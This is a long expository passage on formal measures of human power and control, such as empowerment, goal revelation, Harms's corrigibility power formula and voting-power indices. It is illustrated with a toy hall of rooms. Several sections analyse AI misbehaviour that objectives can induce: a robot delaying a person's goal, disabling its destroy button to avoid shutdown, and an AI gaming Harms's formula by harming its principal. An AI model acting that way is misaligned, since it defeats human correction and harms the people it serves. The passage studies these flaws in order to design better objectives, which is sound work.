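Applying the long-run objective to the hall shows whether the robot gains by waiting. Neither paper includes this calculation, but the 2026 paper contains everything needed to do it.

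The objective assigns a penalty to each step, which is larger when people have less power. For one person, with every exponent except ζ set to 1, the penalty is 1 divided by the sum of squared capabilities. The penalty is 1 per step for a person with 0 bits of power and 1/8 for a person with 3 bits. The robot adds up these penalties, discounting later ones, and prefers a lower total. Suppose the robot and the person both use a discount rate of 0.9.

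If the person enters A at once, the penalty for the hall is 1/3.43 = 0.29. The penalty for room A is 1, which counts as 0.9 because it comes one step later. The total is 1.19.

Now suppose the robot keeps the doors shut for one step. Each room is then two steps away and contributes 0.81² = 0.656. If the two moments in the hall are separate goals, the first contributes 1 and the second 0.81, so the sum is 3.78. The total cost is 1/3.78 + 0.9/3.43 + 0.81 × 1 = 1.34. The robot does better by letting the person in immediately.

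This assumes that the model stops once the person enters A. If the person instead stays in A forever, and being there always fulfills the same goal, room A adds a penalty of 1 at every later step. From the moment of entry, these penalties add up to 10 instead of 1, which reverses the result.

| Robot's choice | Total cost if the model stops in A | Total cost if A repeats forever |
|---|---|---|
| Open the doors at once | 1.19 | 9.29 |
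| Wait one step, with each moment in the hall a separate goal | 1.34 | 8.63 |
| Wait one step, with both moments the same goal | 1.41 | 8.70 |

The person loses the same options in both columns. In the first column, the robot has a reason to hurry because the costs end when the model does. After that, the cost is zero, which is what the formula would assign to a person with unlimited power. Under one of the objective's axioms, adding a final state in which everyone has unlimited power must not change the result. Stopping the model in A therefore has the same effect as assuming that the person has unlimited power from then on.

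In the second column, the robot has a reason to wait because it prefers to delay the long period in which the person has no options. But waiting also lowers the person's capability for every room. If being in the hall is a single goal, the best plan made in advance is to keep the doors shut for eight steps, with a total cost of 7.09. Keeping them shut forever has a total cost of 10, which is worse than opening them at once.

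A robot that could commit to this plan would therefore obey eventually, but one that decides again at each step might not keep to it, because after eight steps it faces the same choice as at the beginning. If the robot has a deadline for opening the doors, it will open them then, since 9.29 is better than 10. Knowing this, it prefers to wait at every earlier step if the deadline is no more than 28 steps away, so the person gets into the room only at the last moment.

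### Which convention the papers follow

The 2026 paper's formula for the long-run objective stops at final states, which favors prompt obedience. But Heitzig and Potham use the other convention in another result, about a robot with a pause button and a destroy button. In that proof, the destroyed state repeats forever and people's reduced power continues to count. They find that the robot will usually let people pause it but will disable the destroy button, because destruction would permanently deprive people of its help.

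This result depends on the final state repeating. If every final state ended the count, the robot would have a reason to obey promptly, but also a reason to leave its destroy button enabled, because being destroyed would spare it all later penalties. When every final state repeats, the robot protects itself but may also hold back a person who wants to do something irreversible.

One could let the destroyed state repeat and stop the count when a person completes a goal. That would be reasonable if completing the goal ended only an episode and the person had other things to do afterward. But the model should then include those things, and once it does, completing a goal may no longer be a great loss.

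Suppose instead that the doors are two-way, and the person enters A and stays there but could return to the hall at any time. The sum in room A is 1 for being there, 0.81 for the hall and 0.656 for each of the other rooms, or 3.12 in total. Even if this state repeats forever, the total cost is 3.17 if the robot opens the doors at once and 3.19 if it waits a step. The person completes the same goal as before, but the robot no longer gains by delaying them.

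## Goal revelation: from possible influence to influence used

Empowerment and individual power both measure what a person could do, not whether they do it. In November 2026, Ruiz-Serra and colleagues, including Heitzig, connected the two through a third quantity that depends on how people use their options.

They imagine an observer who doesn't know which goal a person is pursuing and watches what happens. *Goal revelation* is how much the observer learns about the goal, on average, in bits:

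goal revelation = H(goal) − H(goal given the trajectory)

H is entropy, as before. The *trajectory* is the sequence of states over a fixed number of steps, called a window. The person keeps the same goal throughout the window. The observer sees the states but not the actions. With N equally likely goals, the first term is log₂ N, so revelation cannot exceed log₂ N.

Suppose a person in the hall is equally likely to want room A, B or C, and always enters the room they want. The observer starts with log₂ 3 = 1.58 bits of uncertainty about the goal and has none once the person enters a room, so revelation is 1.58 bits. Empowerment over one step is 2 bits because the person could also have stayed in the hall, which makes four possible outcomes. The difference of 0.42 bits is influence that none of the three goals requires.

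Revelation does not fall if the window continues after the person has entered. Someone who enters A at once and stays for two more steps still reveals 1.58 bits. So does someone who only passes through A, because the trajectory includes every state visited.

### Four quantities in order

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove that four quantities always come in the same order:

floor from individual power ≤ goal revelation ≤ information from actual behavior ≤ empowerment

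| Quantity | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Floor from individual power | How attainable the candidate goals are |
| Goal revelation | How well the outcome identifies the goal the person pursued |
| Information from actual behavior | How much variation in the person's actions, whatever its cause, shows up in the trajectory |
| Empowerment | How much influence the person could have |

The last inequality is the easiest to prove, because empowerment is a maximum over every way the person could act, including the way they actually act.

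The middle inequality holds because the next state depends on the current state and on what people do, so the trajectory can reveal information about a person's goal only through that person's actions. The proof has to allow for people reacting to what happens. Suppose the floor drops someone into a random room and they call out its name. Their words and their location share 1.58 bits of information, but the person has influenced nothing. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues therefore use *directed information*, which counts only what actions convey about later states. Abel, Bowling and colleagues (2025), in *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment*, explain that ordinary mutual information is the sum of the flows in both directions.

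For the first inequality, suppose the observer guesses whichever goal the trajectory satisfied. The guess is right at least as often as the person attains the goal, so the average capability sets a minimum on the observer's success rate. *Fano's inequality*, a standard result in information theory, then limits how uncertain someone can be if they usually guess correctly. If I is individual power, the observer's error rate is at most e = 1 − 2^I/N, and

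floor = log₂ N − h(e) − e × log₂(N − 1)

Here h(e) is the entropy of a yes-or-no event with probability e. If e is higher than the error rate of random guessing, the floor is 0.

Individual power can be higher than empowerment, so it has to be converted before it can serve as a lower bound on empowerment. Heitzig and Potham proved that individual power is never lower than empowerment when a fully rational person makes a single choice, the final outcomes are the goals, and ζ is 1.

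The next table gives all four quantities for the hall over one step, with ζ = 2. The discount rate is 1, which Ruiz-Serra and colleagues allow because the window is finite.

| Situation | Floor | Revelation | Actual behavior | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person always enters the room they want | 1.58 | 1.58 | 1.58 | 2 |
| Person enters a wrong room one time in ten | 0.69 | 1.02 | 1.58 | 2 |
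| Belt carries everyone into A | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Person is already in A | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the second row, the person's mistakes still determine where they end up, so their behavior generates 1.58 bits, but 0.57 of these are unrelated to the goal. The floor is lower than revelation because setting ζ = 2 reduces the credit for unreliable abilities. With ζ = 1, the floor would equal revelation, at 1.02. Discounting also lowers the floor. With the discount rate of 0.9 used earlier, it would be only 0.69 even for someone who always gets the right room.

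All four quantities are 0 once the person is in A, whether or not they wanted to be there, so the loss on entering is as large as before. But a window that starts in the hall includes the step into the room, so the person's use of an option counts even if they have none left at the end.

### Why no goal counts as attained at the start

The floor depends on an assumption opposite to coverage. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues require that the person has attained none of the candidate goals at the start and that no trajectory satisfies two of them. The observer in the proof infers the goal from what the person attained, which works only if this points to at most one goal. Everyone who starts in the hall has already attained the goal of being in the hall, so before anyone acted, an observer could name that as the attained goal.

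If the list includes this goal, the floor can be too high, as the conveyor belt shows. The belt takes the person into A whatever they want, so the trajectory reveals nothing about their goal. But the person's capability is 1 for being in the hall and 1 for being in A, which gives an individual power of 1 bit. With four goals on the list, the formula gives a floor of 0.21 bits, above the true revelation of 0. Without the extra goal, individual power and the floor are both 0 bits.

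The drawback is that individual power is minus infinity in a room with no way out. This isn't a problem for the floor, which never goes below 0, but it would be a serious problem for Heitzig and Potham's robot, because its penalty for each step would become infinite.

### Influence that no goal needs

A person can have a lot of influence over things they don't care about. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues give an example with four rooms and a board of seven switches. The person wants to be in one of the rooms and has three steps. A robot can either make the switches work and keep the rooms shut, or open the rooms and freeze the switches.

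If the switches work, the person can flip one of the seven or do nothing at each of three steps, which gives 512 possible trajectories, or 9 bits of empowerment. But a person who wants to reach a room ignores the switches and keeps trying a door that won't open. Revelation and the person's capability for every room are both 0.

If the rooms are open, the person can enter any of the four at any of the three steps, or stay outside. That gives 13 trajectories, or 3.70 bits of empowerment. The person goes straight to the room they want, so revelation is 2 bits, the maximum for four goals, and every capability is 1.

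An assistant that maximized empowerment would therefore choose the useless board, by a margin of 5.3 bits. The margin grows without limit as one adds switches or steps. The person could use the switches to signal which room they want, but this would raise revelation to at most 2 bits and would not open the doors.

The board is artificial, but much of the influence people have in ordinary life is also useless to them. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues point out that people care whether a room is clean, not where each particle of dust is. When someone completes a goal and their empowerment falls sharply, most of what they lose may therefore be influence they had no use for.

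### Revealing a goal without attaining it

Revelation has a different weakness, which is that it can stay high even when a person never achieves their goal. Suppose someone rearranges the hall so that the door marked A leads to room B, B leads to C, and C leads to A. A person who trusts the signs never gets the room they want. An observer who knows about the change can still work out the goal from the room the person enters, so revelation remains 1.58 bits.

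Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove that the same is true of any such rearrangement. In their numerical example with two goals, an interface does what the person intends 90 percent of the time. When it fails, the failure looks the same for both goals. The observer therefore learns the full 1 bit 90 percent of the time and nothing otherwise, so revelation is 0.9 bits. If the interface swaps the two outcomes, revelation is still 0.9 bits, but the capability for each goal drops from 0.9 to 0 and the floor drops from 0.53 bits to 0. An assistant that maximized revelation would have no reason to prefer the working interface.

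Reddy, Levine and Dragan (2022) noticed a simpler version of this problem in *First Contact*. Shuffling the keys on a keyboard does not change how much information a user's keystrokes convey about the letters that appear. They assumed that confusing interfaces make people's commands more erratic, so their score also rises when commands depend consistently on the situation. In 540,000 examples of people typing, controlling simulated robots and playing video games, the combined score had an average rank correlation of 0.43 with task success. Capability detects a scrambled interface without assuming anything about confusion, but it requires someone to specify the goals.

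The proof about scrambling assumes that the person doesn't adapt. Someone who discovered that the door marked A leads to B could use it whenever they wanted B, and their capabilities would return to 1. But if the rooms have no way out, a person who learned this by trying a door couldn't use what they had learned.

### Acting without generating information

Revelation resembles the test from voting theory described earlier, in which we vary what a person wants and check where they end up. Revelation is high when people with different goals end up in different places. In the scrambled hall, the outcome also varies with the goal but never matches it, so we can't measure control only by how strongly outcomes depend on what people want.

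The warning quoted earlier, that none of these quantities measures the control a person exerted, applies even to the information from actual behavior, which looks most like control. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues test this warning on a person who pursues a goal deterministically. Suppose the observer already knows that this person wants A and will go there. The person opens the door and reaches A, yet revelation and the information from their behavior are both 0, because the observer learns nothing new. Their empowerment in the hall is still 2 bits. If they had tossed a coin to choose between A and B, the information from their behavior would have been 1 bit, but they would have reached A only half the time.

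Lucas and Precup (2026), in *A Bellman Optimality Equation for Plasticity*, found a similar result in an environment with two states and two actions. The policy that made an agent's actions depend most on what it observed always took one action in the first state and the other in the second. Its actions reflected about 0.92 bits of information from the states but conveyed 0 bits to later states, because the current state already determined the action and seeing the action added no information about what came next. The policy that conveyed the most information to later states chose its actions partly at random.

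As with effective empowerment, the score of 0 for the person who walks into A therefore depends as much on the observer as on the person. The same walk reveals 1.58 bits to an observer who thought all three rooms equally likely.

The result also depends on the list of goals. Suppose again that 14 goals can be satisfied only in room A, and that B and C have one goal each. People with any of the 14 goals behave the same way, so their trajectories look alike. The observer starts with 4 bits of uncertainty and learns only 0.67 bits. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues call this loss *aliasing* and distinguish it from *ambiguity*, where people behave differently but the results look the same, for example because chance decides where a door leads.

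### How often the measures agree

The toggle board and the scrambled interface are designed to make the measures disagree. To compare the measures in ordinary cases, Ruiz-Serra and colleagues simulated 50,000 states, 50 in each of 1,000 random environments. In each state, a person chose one of eight actions, and each action led to one of five outcomes, with random probabilities. Any outcome could be the person's goal, and the person always took the action most likely to achieve it.

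Mean empowerment was 0.585 bits, mean revelation was 0.497 bits, and the mean floor was 0.274 bits. The information from actual behavior equaled revelation because the person never acted at random. Individual power averaged 1.228 bits before conversion, more than twice mean empowerment. Of the observer's initial 2.32 bits of uncertainty, 1.687 bits remained because of ambiguity and 0.138 bits because of aliasing.

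The four quantities were in the predicted order in every state, but they were often highest in different states, so assistants that maximized different ones would often choose different states. The state with the most empowerment also had the most revelation in 57.8 percent of environments, and the state with the most revelation had the highest floor in 41.8 percent. The measures are still clearly related, since two random picks from 50 states would match only 2 percent of the time, and the state with the highest floor was on average at the 96th percentile for revelation.

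These figures probably overstate the agreement in other settings. The simulation had no useless switches or scrambled outcomes, and either could eliminate the agreement. Agreement also fell when the researchers added actions and outcomes.

### A floor from records of use

The floor derived from individual power requires a model of how people would pursue goals they don't currently have. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues derive a second floor that requires only records of what happened. It uses P, the proportion of windows in which people attained the goal they were pursuing, and K, the average number of the N candidate goals satisfied in a window, whether or not people intended to satisfy them. K/N is then the probability that a window satisfies a candidate goal picked at random.

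goal revelation ≥ P × log₂(P/(K/N)) + (1 − P) × log₂((1 − P)/(1 − K/N))

The right-hand side measures how far the success rate is from the rate chance would produce. In the hall, everyone ends up in one of three rooms, so K/N is 1/3. The floor is 1.58 bits if people always get the room they want, and 1.02 bits if they enter a wrong room one time in ten. On the conveyor belt, a third of people happen to want A, so P equals K/N and the floor is 0.

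Ruiz-Serra and colleagues suggest using this to monitor whether the users of an AI system are gradually losing power. The records must include what each user was trying to do, and the estimate is only as accurate as those labels. They advise against using the estimate to train the system, because rewarding the system based on it would corrupt the measurement.

This floor is based on success, so it treats goal completion differently from a measure of remaining options. A person who wanted A and enters it raises P, even though they can't leave. The loss of options shows up only if the records continue into later windows, when the person can no longer attain anything new.

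The floor can also be high when people never get what they want. In the scrambled hall, P is 0 and the floor is log₂(3/2) = 0.58 bits, because failing every time is also far from chance. Anyone who uses the floor as a monitor therefore also needs to check that P is above K/N.

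## Judging control after the event: optimization scores and votes

The floor from records of use rates many windows together. It is also possible to score a single outcome after it has happened, by asking how hard it would have been to get by accident. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Measuring Optimization Power*, proposed a score of this kind. It requires the agent's ranking of the possible outcomes and a way to weight them, such as counting each one once:

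optimization power = log₂ (number of possible outcomes / number at least as good as the actual one)

The hall has four possible outcomes. For an agent that wants A, only A is at least as good as A, so an agent in room A scores log₂ 4 = 2 bits. This equals its empowerment before it went in, and the score stays at 2 bits while the agent remains there. An agent that cares only about A and fell into B scores 0 bits, because all four outcomes are at least as good as B. If B was its second choice, it scores 1 bit. The score therefore distinguishes reaching the goal from merely losing options, which empowerment could not do.

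Whether the score matches empowerment depends on the goal and on which outcomes are counted. An agent that wants to be in A or B scores only 1 bit for entering A, although its empowerment in the hall was 2 bits. Suppose the building also has 97 locked rooms. If they count as possible outcomes, an agent that wants only A scores log₂ 101 = 6.66 bits for entering it, although it could never have entered the locked rooms. One commenter on Yudkowsky's post asked how the calculation should change when some desirable outcomes are impossible.

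### Luck in the score

An agent that picks a door with its eyes shut and happens to enter A also scores 2 bits, and so does an agent that the conveyor belt carries there. The formula uses only the outcome and the agent's preferences, so it can't distinguish these agents from one that read the signs.

Repeating the trial helps distinguish the blind agent from one that reads the signs. If the blind agent chooses among its four actions at random, it reaches A one time in four and averages 0.5 bits, while the agent that reads the signs averages 2 bits. But random choice never brings the average score down to zero. With a very large number of outcomes, all ranked differently, an agent that gets one at random scores about 1.44 bits on average.

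Yudkowsky treats a high score as evidence that something steered toward the outcome, because the score measures how surprising the outcome would be otherwise. Calculating it requires knowing what the agent wanted. After any irregular sequence of 30 coin flips, one can imagine a mind that wanted exactly that sequence and would therefore score 30 bits. To exclude such cases, Yudkowsky requires that describing the agent's goal and abilities shorten the description of what happens by more than the length it adds.

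A single visit to room A fails this test. It takes 2 bits to say which of four equally likely goals the agent has, and knowing the goal saves at most the 2 bits needed to say where the agent went, so an observer saves nothing overall. A second visit would give a net saving because the observer would already know the goal, but the agent can't make one if the room has no way out.

Another commenter objected to counting every outcome "at least as good" as the actual one. If any optimizer in the area would have achieved at least 100 bits, an outcome of only 10 bits is evidence that no optimizer was there, even though chance would produce an outcome at least that good only once in 1,024 tries.

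### Attempts to repair the score

A different baseline can handle the belt case. The summary in *[SEQ RERUN] Measuring Optimization Power* (2012) measures how improbable it is that the goal would be achieved without the optimizing process. On the belt, the agent would reach A anyway, so it scores 0 bits. On an ordinary floor, an agent that did nothing would never reach A, so the probability is 0 and the score for going in is infinite.

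Random action is a more moderate baseline. In *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, mattmacdermott (2023) reviewed several proposed measures for someone choosing among actions to achieve an outcome. If all four actions in the hall are equally likely, the chance of reaching A in one step is 1/4, so entering A scores 2 bits. Locked rooms no longer raise the score, and the belt still scores 0 bits because every action leads to A.

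But the result now depends on how one lists the actions. If there are ten ways of waiting, such as standing, sitting and humming, there are 13 actions and entering A scores 3.70 bits. Empowerment avoids this problem because it uses the best mixture of actions, which duplicates don't improve. The score also depends on when it is measured. After two steps of random action, the agent is in A with probability 0.31, so the score for being there falls to 1.68 bits.

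Yudkowsky also suggested scoring the plan by its expected result. Suppose every door opens onto a random room, and the agent goes through one and finds itself in A. The outcome scores 2 bits, but the plan scores only log₂(4/3) = 0.42 bits, because the three doors were equally good plans and only waiting was worse. Scoring the plan removes luck in what happens after a choice but not in the choice itself, because on an ordinary floor the blind agent that picks door A has picked the best plan.

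Other proposals concern effort. A reader pointed out that climbing the only hill in a landscape seems easier than finding the highest of many, though both may score the same. Yudkowsky replied that the score is not meant to measure effort. A commenter on *[SEQ RERUN] Measuring Optimization Power* proposed bits per second, but noted that this rate grows with clock speed, and speeding up a desk calculator doesn't make it intelligent. In *How to measure optimisation power*, one participant argued that the original score already accounts for the use of resources such as memory, since an agent that wastes them will achieve less. None of these proposals accounts for luck in the hall, because the blind agent takes one step, just like the agent that reads the signs.

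### Swapping the values behind the choice

The difference between those two agents shows up when one asks what each would have done if it had wanted something else. In 2024, Max Harms turned this question into a formula as part of a series on corrigibility, the property of an AI system that lets people correct it or shut it down. Harms wanted the AI to increase the power of its *principal*, the person it answers to:

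power = average of [v(outcome if the principal acts on v) − v(outcome if the principal acts on v′)]

Here v and v′ are two sets of values, drawn independently from the same fixed distribution. The formula compares the outcome when the principal acts on v with the outcome when the principal acts on v′, using v to rate both.

Another condition is that anything in the world that responds directly to the principal's values responds to v′ in both halves of the formula. Harms gives the example of a queen whose servants read her body language and always bring her favorite food, whatever she orders. She gets what she wants, but her power over her diet is 0 because her orders make no difference.

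Suppose the principal in the hall is equally likely to want A, B or C, and values the wanted room at 1 and everything else at 0. If they go where they want, the first term is 1. The second is 1/3, the chance that someone with randomly drawn values would go to the same room. Their power is 1 − 1/3 = 2/3. The table compares this measure with the two versions of the optimization score for a person who wants A.

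| What happens | Score, counting outcomes | Score, random actions as baseline | Harms's measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads the signs and enters A | 2 bits | 2 bits | 0.67 |
| Picks a door blindly and enters A | 2 bits | 2 bits | 0 |
| Belt carries them into A | 2 bits | 0 bits | 0 |
| Signs are scrambled, so they enter B | 0 bits | 0 bits | −0.33 |
| Was already in A | 2 bits | 0 bits | 0 |

Only Harms's measure picks out the first row. It is also negative for the scrambled signs, where goal revelation stayed at its maximum, because following the signs is worse for this person than acting on random values. The last column rates the person's situation and way of choosing, so the blind agent would score 0 whichever room it entered.

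### Options that nobody uses

Harms's measure also counts rooms the person will never enter. If someone locks B and C, a person who wants one of them tries the door and stays in the hall. The difference between the two terms is still 2/3 for a person who wants A, but both terms are 0 for a person who wants B or C. The average therefore falls from 0.67 to 0.22, even if the person actually wants A and would notice no change.

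Harms deliberately averaged over a fixed distribution of values. If the formula used someone's likely values instead, an AI could raise that person's power by making those values more random. If it used only the values they actually have, v and v′ would always be the same and everyone's power would be 0.

An option still counts only if some values in the distribution would lead the person to use it. The board of useless switches adds nothing, provided none of those values include caring about switches. The formula also uses what the person would actually do, so a door they would overlook adds nothing either. In these respects the measure is closer to goal revelation than to empowerment.

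Once the person is in A, their power is 0, so the original question returns when the AI considers more than one moment. Suppose there are three equally weighted steps and only the final room matters. If the AI opens the doors at once, the person's power is 0.67 at the first step and 0 afterward. If it waits until the last step, their power is 0, 0 and then 0.67. The totals are equal, so the AI has no reason to hurry. Harms noticed that an AI that weights all moments equally might refuse to spend resources because the principal could want them later, and suggested giving more weight to the present. Any extra weight on the first step breaks the tie in favor of opening the doors at once.

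### A flaw in the subtraction

Harms pointed out a worse problem with the formula in 2025. An AI can raise the score by minimizing the second term, which could make real people suffer, not just hypothetical ones.

Add a pit to the hall that everyone values at −1, and suppose the AI can see both the principal's values and their action. It obeys when the two don't match and drops the principal into the pit when they do. In the first term, the action comes from v and the AI sees v′. These match one time in three, so the term averages 2/3 − 1/3 = 1/3. In the second term, both come from v′, so they always match and the term is −1. The principal's power is 1/3 − (−1) ≈ 1.33, twice the score for an AI that lets people into the room they want. But real people's actions tend to match their values, so this AI would usually drop them into the pit.

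Dropping the second term removes this incentive, since the obedient AI then scores 1 and the one with the pit scores 1/3. But the belt also scores 1/3, so the formula again counts success that nobody controlled. Harms also worried that such an AI would act on typical values whenever a person's wishes were unclear, and recommended discarding the formula. The comparison can still describe a situation in which nobody is optimizing for it, as it does in the table.

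### Three people and one door

So far, a single agent has chosen the room. Suppose three people in the hall must all go into the same room, A or B, and decide by majority vote. Each votes for the room they want, and all eight combinations of votes are equally likely.

A voter is *successful* if they get the result they voted for, and *decisive* if they also would not have got it by voting the other way. A voter is decisive when the other two disagree, which has a probability of 1/2. When the other two agree, the third has an even chance of agreeing with them, so the probability of success is 1/2 + 1/2 × 1/2 = 3/4.

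Lionel Penrose, a British geneticist and psychiatrist, connected these two numbers in 1946. According to Felsenthal and Machover's *Voting Power Measurement* (2004), he defined the power of a vote as the amount by which the voter's chance of being on the winning side exceeds one half. Here that amount is 1/4. Penrose stated that it always equals half the probability of being decisive, so success = 1/2 + decisiveness/2. In 1952 he doubled this measure, making power equal to decisiveness.

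Harms's formula gives the same 1/4 if the outcome is worth 1 to a voter who gets the room they want and 0 otherwise. The first term, 3/4, is the chance of success. The second, 1/2, is the chance that the result suits a voter whose vote is unrelated to their wishes.

Brian Barry called the remaining part of success "luck" in a 1980 article that asked whether it is better to be powerful or lucky. Lukes and Haglund (2005), in *Power and Luck*, quote his definition of luck as "the probability of getting what you want without trying". Decisiveness is how much trying increases this probability, and success is the sum of luck and decisiveness. In Lukes and Haglund's example, if Mexico's interests coincide more closely with those of the United States than Costa Rica's do, that makes Mexico luckier but no more powerful.

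Later voting theorists kept the sum but changed its parts. *Success versus decisiveness* (2004) defines luck as success without decisiveness, and remarks that "irrelevance" might be a better word. In the three-person vote, luck in this sense is 1/4, which added to a decisiveness of 1/2 gives a 3/4 probability of success. Barry's own definition depends on what would happen if the voter didn't vote. If a coin settles ties between the other two, the voter would get the preferred room half the time, so luck is 1/2 and voting adds only 1/4. Whether luck or the vote contributes more to a voter's success therefore depends on whether the alternative to voting for A is voting for B or not voting.

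### When the two numbers come apart

Because of Penrose's equation, some theorists treat success and decisiveness as the same quantity on two scales. *Success versus decisiveness* proves that the equation holds for every voting rule only if all combinations of votes are equally likely. Suppose each of the three people wants A with probability 0.9, independently of the others. Each person's chance of being decisive is then 0.18, and their chance of success is 0.91 rather than the 0.59 that Penrose's equation would give. If they always agree, success is certain and nobody is ever decisive.

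For this reason, Laruelle and Valenciano (2005), in *Assessing success and decisiveness in voting situations*, require both the voting rule and a probability distribution for how people vote. Equal probabilities describe what the rule allows, while a realistic distribution describes what is likely to happen. Under a realistic distribution, predictable people appear to have less influence, as they do when information from actual behavior is used.

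The rule also matters when one result is irreversible. Suppose the group enters A only if all three agree, and otherwise stays in the hall. If all combinations of votes are equally likely, each person is decisive with probability 1/4, whichever way they vote. But a person who wants to enter succeeds only one time in four, while a person who wants to stay always succeeds. *Success versus decisiveness* points out that decisiveness does not capture this difference, which can matter a great deal when rejecting a proposal keeps things as they are.

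In a rival tradition, power is something the winners receive. The Shapley–Shubik index of 1954 came from the theory of bargaining games. On the reading Felsenthal and Machover criticize, it measures a voter's expected share of a fixed prize. They quote Lloyd Shapley's statement that "the acquisition of power is the payoff". If that were right, voters would gain power when they achieved their goal. Felsenthal and Machover object that most votes have no prize for the winners to divide. In the hall, the person who voted for B ends up in A with everyone else. The index is also 1/3 for each person under both majority and unanimity, although moving from majority to unanimity halves each person's chance of being decisive.

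### Who controlled a unanimous vote

Probabilities describe the position before the vote. Once the votes are in, each person either was decisive or was not.

| Result | Combinations | Decisive | Successful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two votes to one | 6 of 8 | Both winners | Both winners |
| Unanimous | 2 of 8 | Nobody | All three |

After a 2–1 vote for A, either member of the majority could have sent the group to B by voting differently, but after a unanimous vote, no single member could have. If a person exercises control only when a different choice by that person would have changed the result, then more agreement means less control. Nobody controlled the unanimous vote by this definition, even though the group is in A because its members voted to go there.

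Some theories of causation avoid this conclusion by changing the test. Under the *NESS* test, a condition contributes to an outcome if it is a necessary element of a sufficient set, meaning a set of conditions that together are enough to produce the outcome. Any two votes for A are enough, and each vote is necessary to a pair it belongs to, so all three people contributed to the unanimous result. After a 2–1 vote, only the two winners contributed.

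In *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility*, Braham and van Hees (2009) use this test to argue that theorists have been too quick to conclude that nobody is individually responsible for what a group does. On their account, a person is responsible only if they freely chose an action, the action contributed in the NESS sense, and they believed they had a way to avoid contributing. All three voters can meet these conditions, even though none could have kept the group out of A.

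Braham and van Hees also measure degrees of contribution, in effect by counting the sufficient sets in which each vote is necessary and turning the counts into shares. In a three-person vote, each winner's share is 1/2 if the result is 2–1 and 1/3 if it is unanimous. If 1,001 people all vote for A, each gets 1/1,001, although 500 of them could have switched without changing the result. This measure assumes that one cause can contribute more than another. In *How Much Did Each of the Authors of This Paper Causally Contribute*, Baron, Beebee and colleagues (2025) list Braham and van Hees among the philosophers who think so.

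Under this approach, a person can get credit for an outcome they could not have changed. Suppose someone on the conveyor belt also walks toward A. Walking and the open door are together enough to reach A without the belt, so the NESS test counts the walking as a contribution. Harms's measure gives this person 0, because they would have reached A whatever they wanted. Both answers are reasonable, but the NESS test concerns what brought the person to A, while Harms's measure concerns whether getting there was up to them.

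One could instead give the credit to a set of people. *Are Citizens Causally Responsible for Voting Outcomes?* treats voters as members of a set that makes a difference together. Any two of the three people could have changed the unanimous result by switching, so each pair had control that neither member had alone. But this leaves open how much control each person exercised.

In *Voids or Fragmentation*, Braham and van Hees study *voids*, in which nobody is responsible for an outcome, and *fragmentation*, in which different people are responsible for different features of it. They prove that, for a large class of situations, a procedure without a dictator can rule out voids only by allowing fragmentation. Suppose two people in the hall may each rule out a different room. The first rules out B, the second rules out C, and the group goes into A. The first is responsible for the group not being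 in B and the second for it not being in C, but neither chose A.

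## The dispute in political theory over power and its exercise

Political theorists have long disagreed about whether power consists in making a difference on a particular occasion, which a record of votes can show, or in being able to make one. Turner and colleagues took the second view when they defined POWER. Critics of this view worry that it lets people attribute great power to someone whom nobody has ever seen use it.

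### Power as results

The philosopher Bertrand Russell defined power in 1938 as the production of intended effects. He added that if two people have similar desires, and one achieves everything the other does and more, that person has more power. By this standard, an agent that wants room A and enters it has more power than one that wants A but waits in the hall. If an agent wants A but falls into B, entering B does not count as power because the agent did not intend it.

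The American political scientist Robert Dahl gave a definition that could be put into numbers. Dahl, in *The Concept of Power* (1957), compared a policeman who diverts traffic with someone on a street corner who silently commands every driver to keep to the right. The drivers do what both of them want, but they would have kept to the right anyway. So Dahl defined one person's power over another as the extent to which they can get the other to do something the other would not have done otherwise:

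amount of power = P(response if A acts) − P(response if A does not act)

In Dahl's example, a student has a 1 percent chance of reading a certain book over the holidays. If the teacher threatens to fail the student for not reading it, the chance rises to 99 percent, so the teacher's power is 0.99 − 0.01 = 0.98. Dahl considered only relations between people, but the same subtraction applies to the agent in the hall. On an ordinary floor, the agent is certain to reach A if it walks in and certain not to if it waits, which gives 1 − 0 = 1. On the conveyor belt, it reaches A either way, which gives 1 − 1 = 0.

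The teacher has this power even without making the threat, since the formula depends only on what would happen in each case. But in the same article, Dahl also described power as a successful attempt to change what someone does. Lukes (2005), in *Power: A Radical View*, points out that the two descriptions differ, because "can get" refers to a capacity and "successful attempt" to its exercise.

Dahl's research on American politics measured power by its exercise. The sociologists C. Wright Mills and Floyd Hunter had argued in the 1950s that small elites dominated the country and its cities. Dahl replied in 1958 that a proper test needs a well-defined group and a fair sample of important decisions on which that group wants something different from everyone else, and that the group is a ruling elite only if it regularly wins. He then studied decisions about redevelopment, schools and party nominations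 in New Haven, Connecticut, and published the results in 1961 as *Who Governs?* For each decision, he recorded whose proposals were adopted, who vetoed others' proposals, and whose proposals failed. He counted the people with the largest share of the successes as the most influential. Different people were most influential in different areas, so Dahl concluded that no single elite governed the city.

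A score that counts someone's successes goes up when they achieve a goal and doesn't go down when they run out of options. Someone who won ten contests and can no longer affect anything still has a score of ten.

### Power as a capacity

Thomas Hobbes had taken the opposite view in *Leviathan* (1651), defining a person's power as their "present means, to obtain some future apparent good". A good that someone already has therefore counts as power only if it helps them get another. Hobbes thought it usually does. He described happiness as a continual progress from one desire to the next, in which attaining one thing prepares the way for another. Room A is an exception, because an agent that can never leave it cannot use it as a means to anything else.

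Mills held a similar view of the American elite. He thought it mattered most that its members held positions from which they could make important decisions, whether or not they did.

In 1975, the philosopher Anthony Kenny distinguished an ability from both its exercise and its *vehicle*, the thing that makes the ability possible. Whisky has the power to intoxicate even in a sealed bottle. The vehicle of this power is the alcohol, and the power is exercised when someone gets drunk. Peter Morriss applied these distinctions to political science in *Power: A Philosophical Analysis*. The *exercise fallacy*, as he called it, equates a power with its use, and the *vehicle fallacy* equates it with the resources that make it possible.

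Treating the New Haven scores as power itself, rather than as evidence of power, would be an exercise fallacy. Treating the number of doors in the hall as the agent's power would be a vehicle fallacy, because a locked door would raise the count without letting the agent do anything more. Dahl avoided the vehicle fallacy by calling the resources behind a power inert until someone exploits them.

Morriss also distinguished *ability*, what someone could do under suitable conditions, from *ableness*, what they can do under their actual conditions. A pianist on an island with no piano has the ability to play but not the ableness. An agent in room A still has the ability to walk through doors, so it lost ableness but no ability by entering A. The formulas discussed so far measure ableness, because they depend on where the agent's actions would actually lead.

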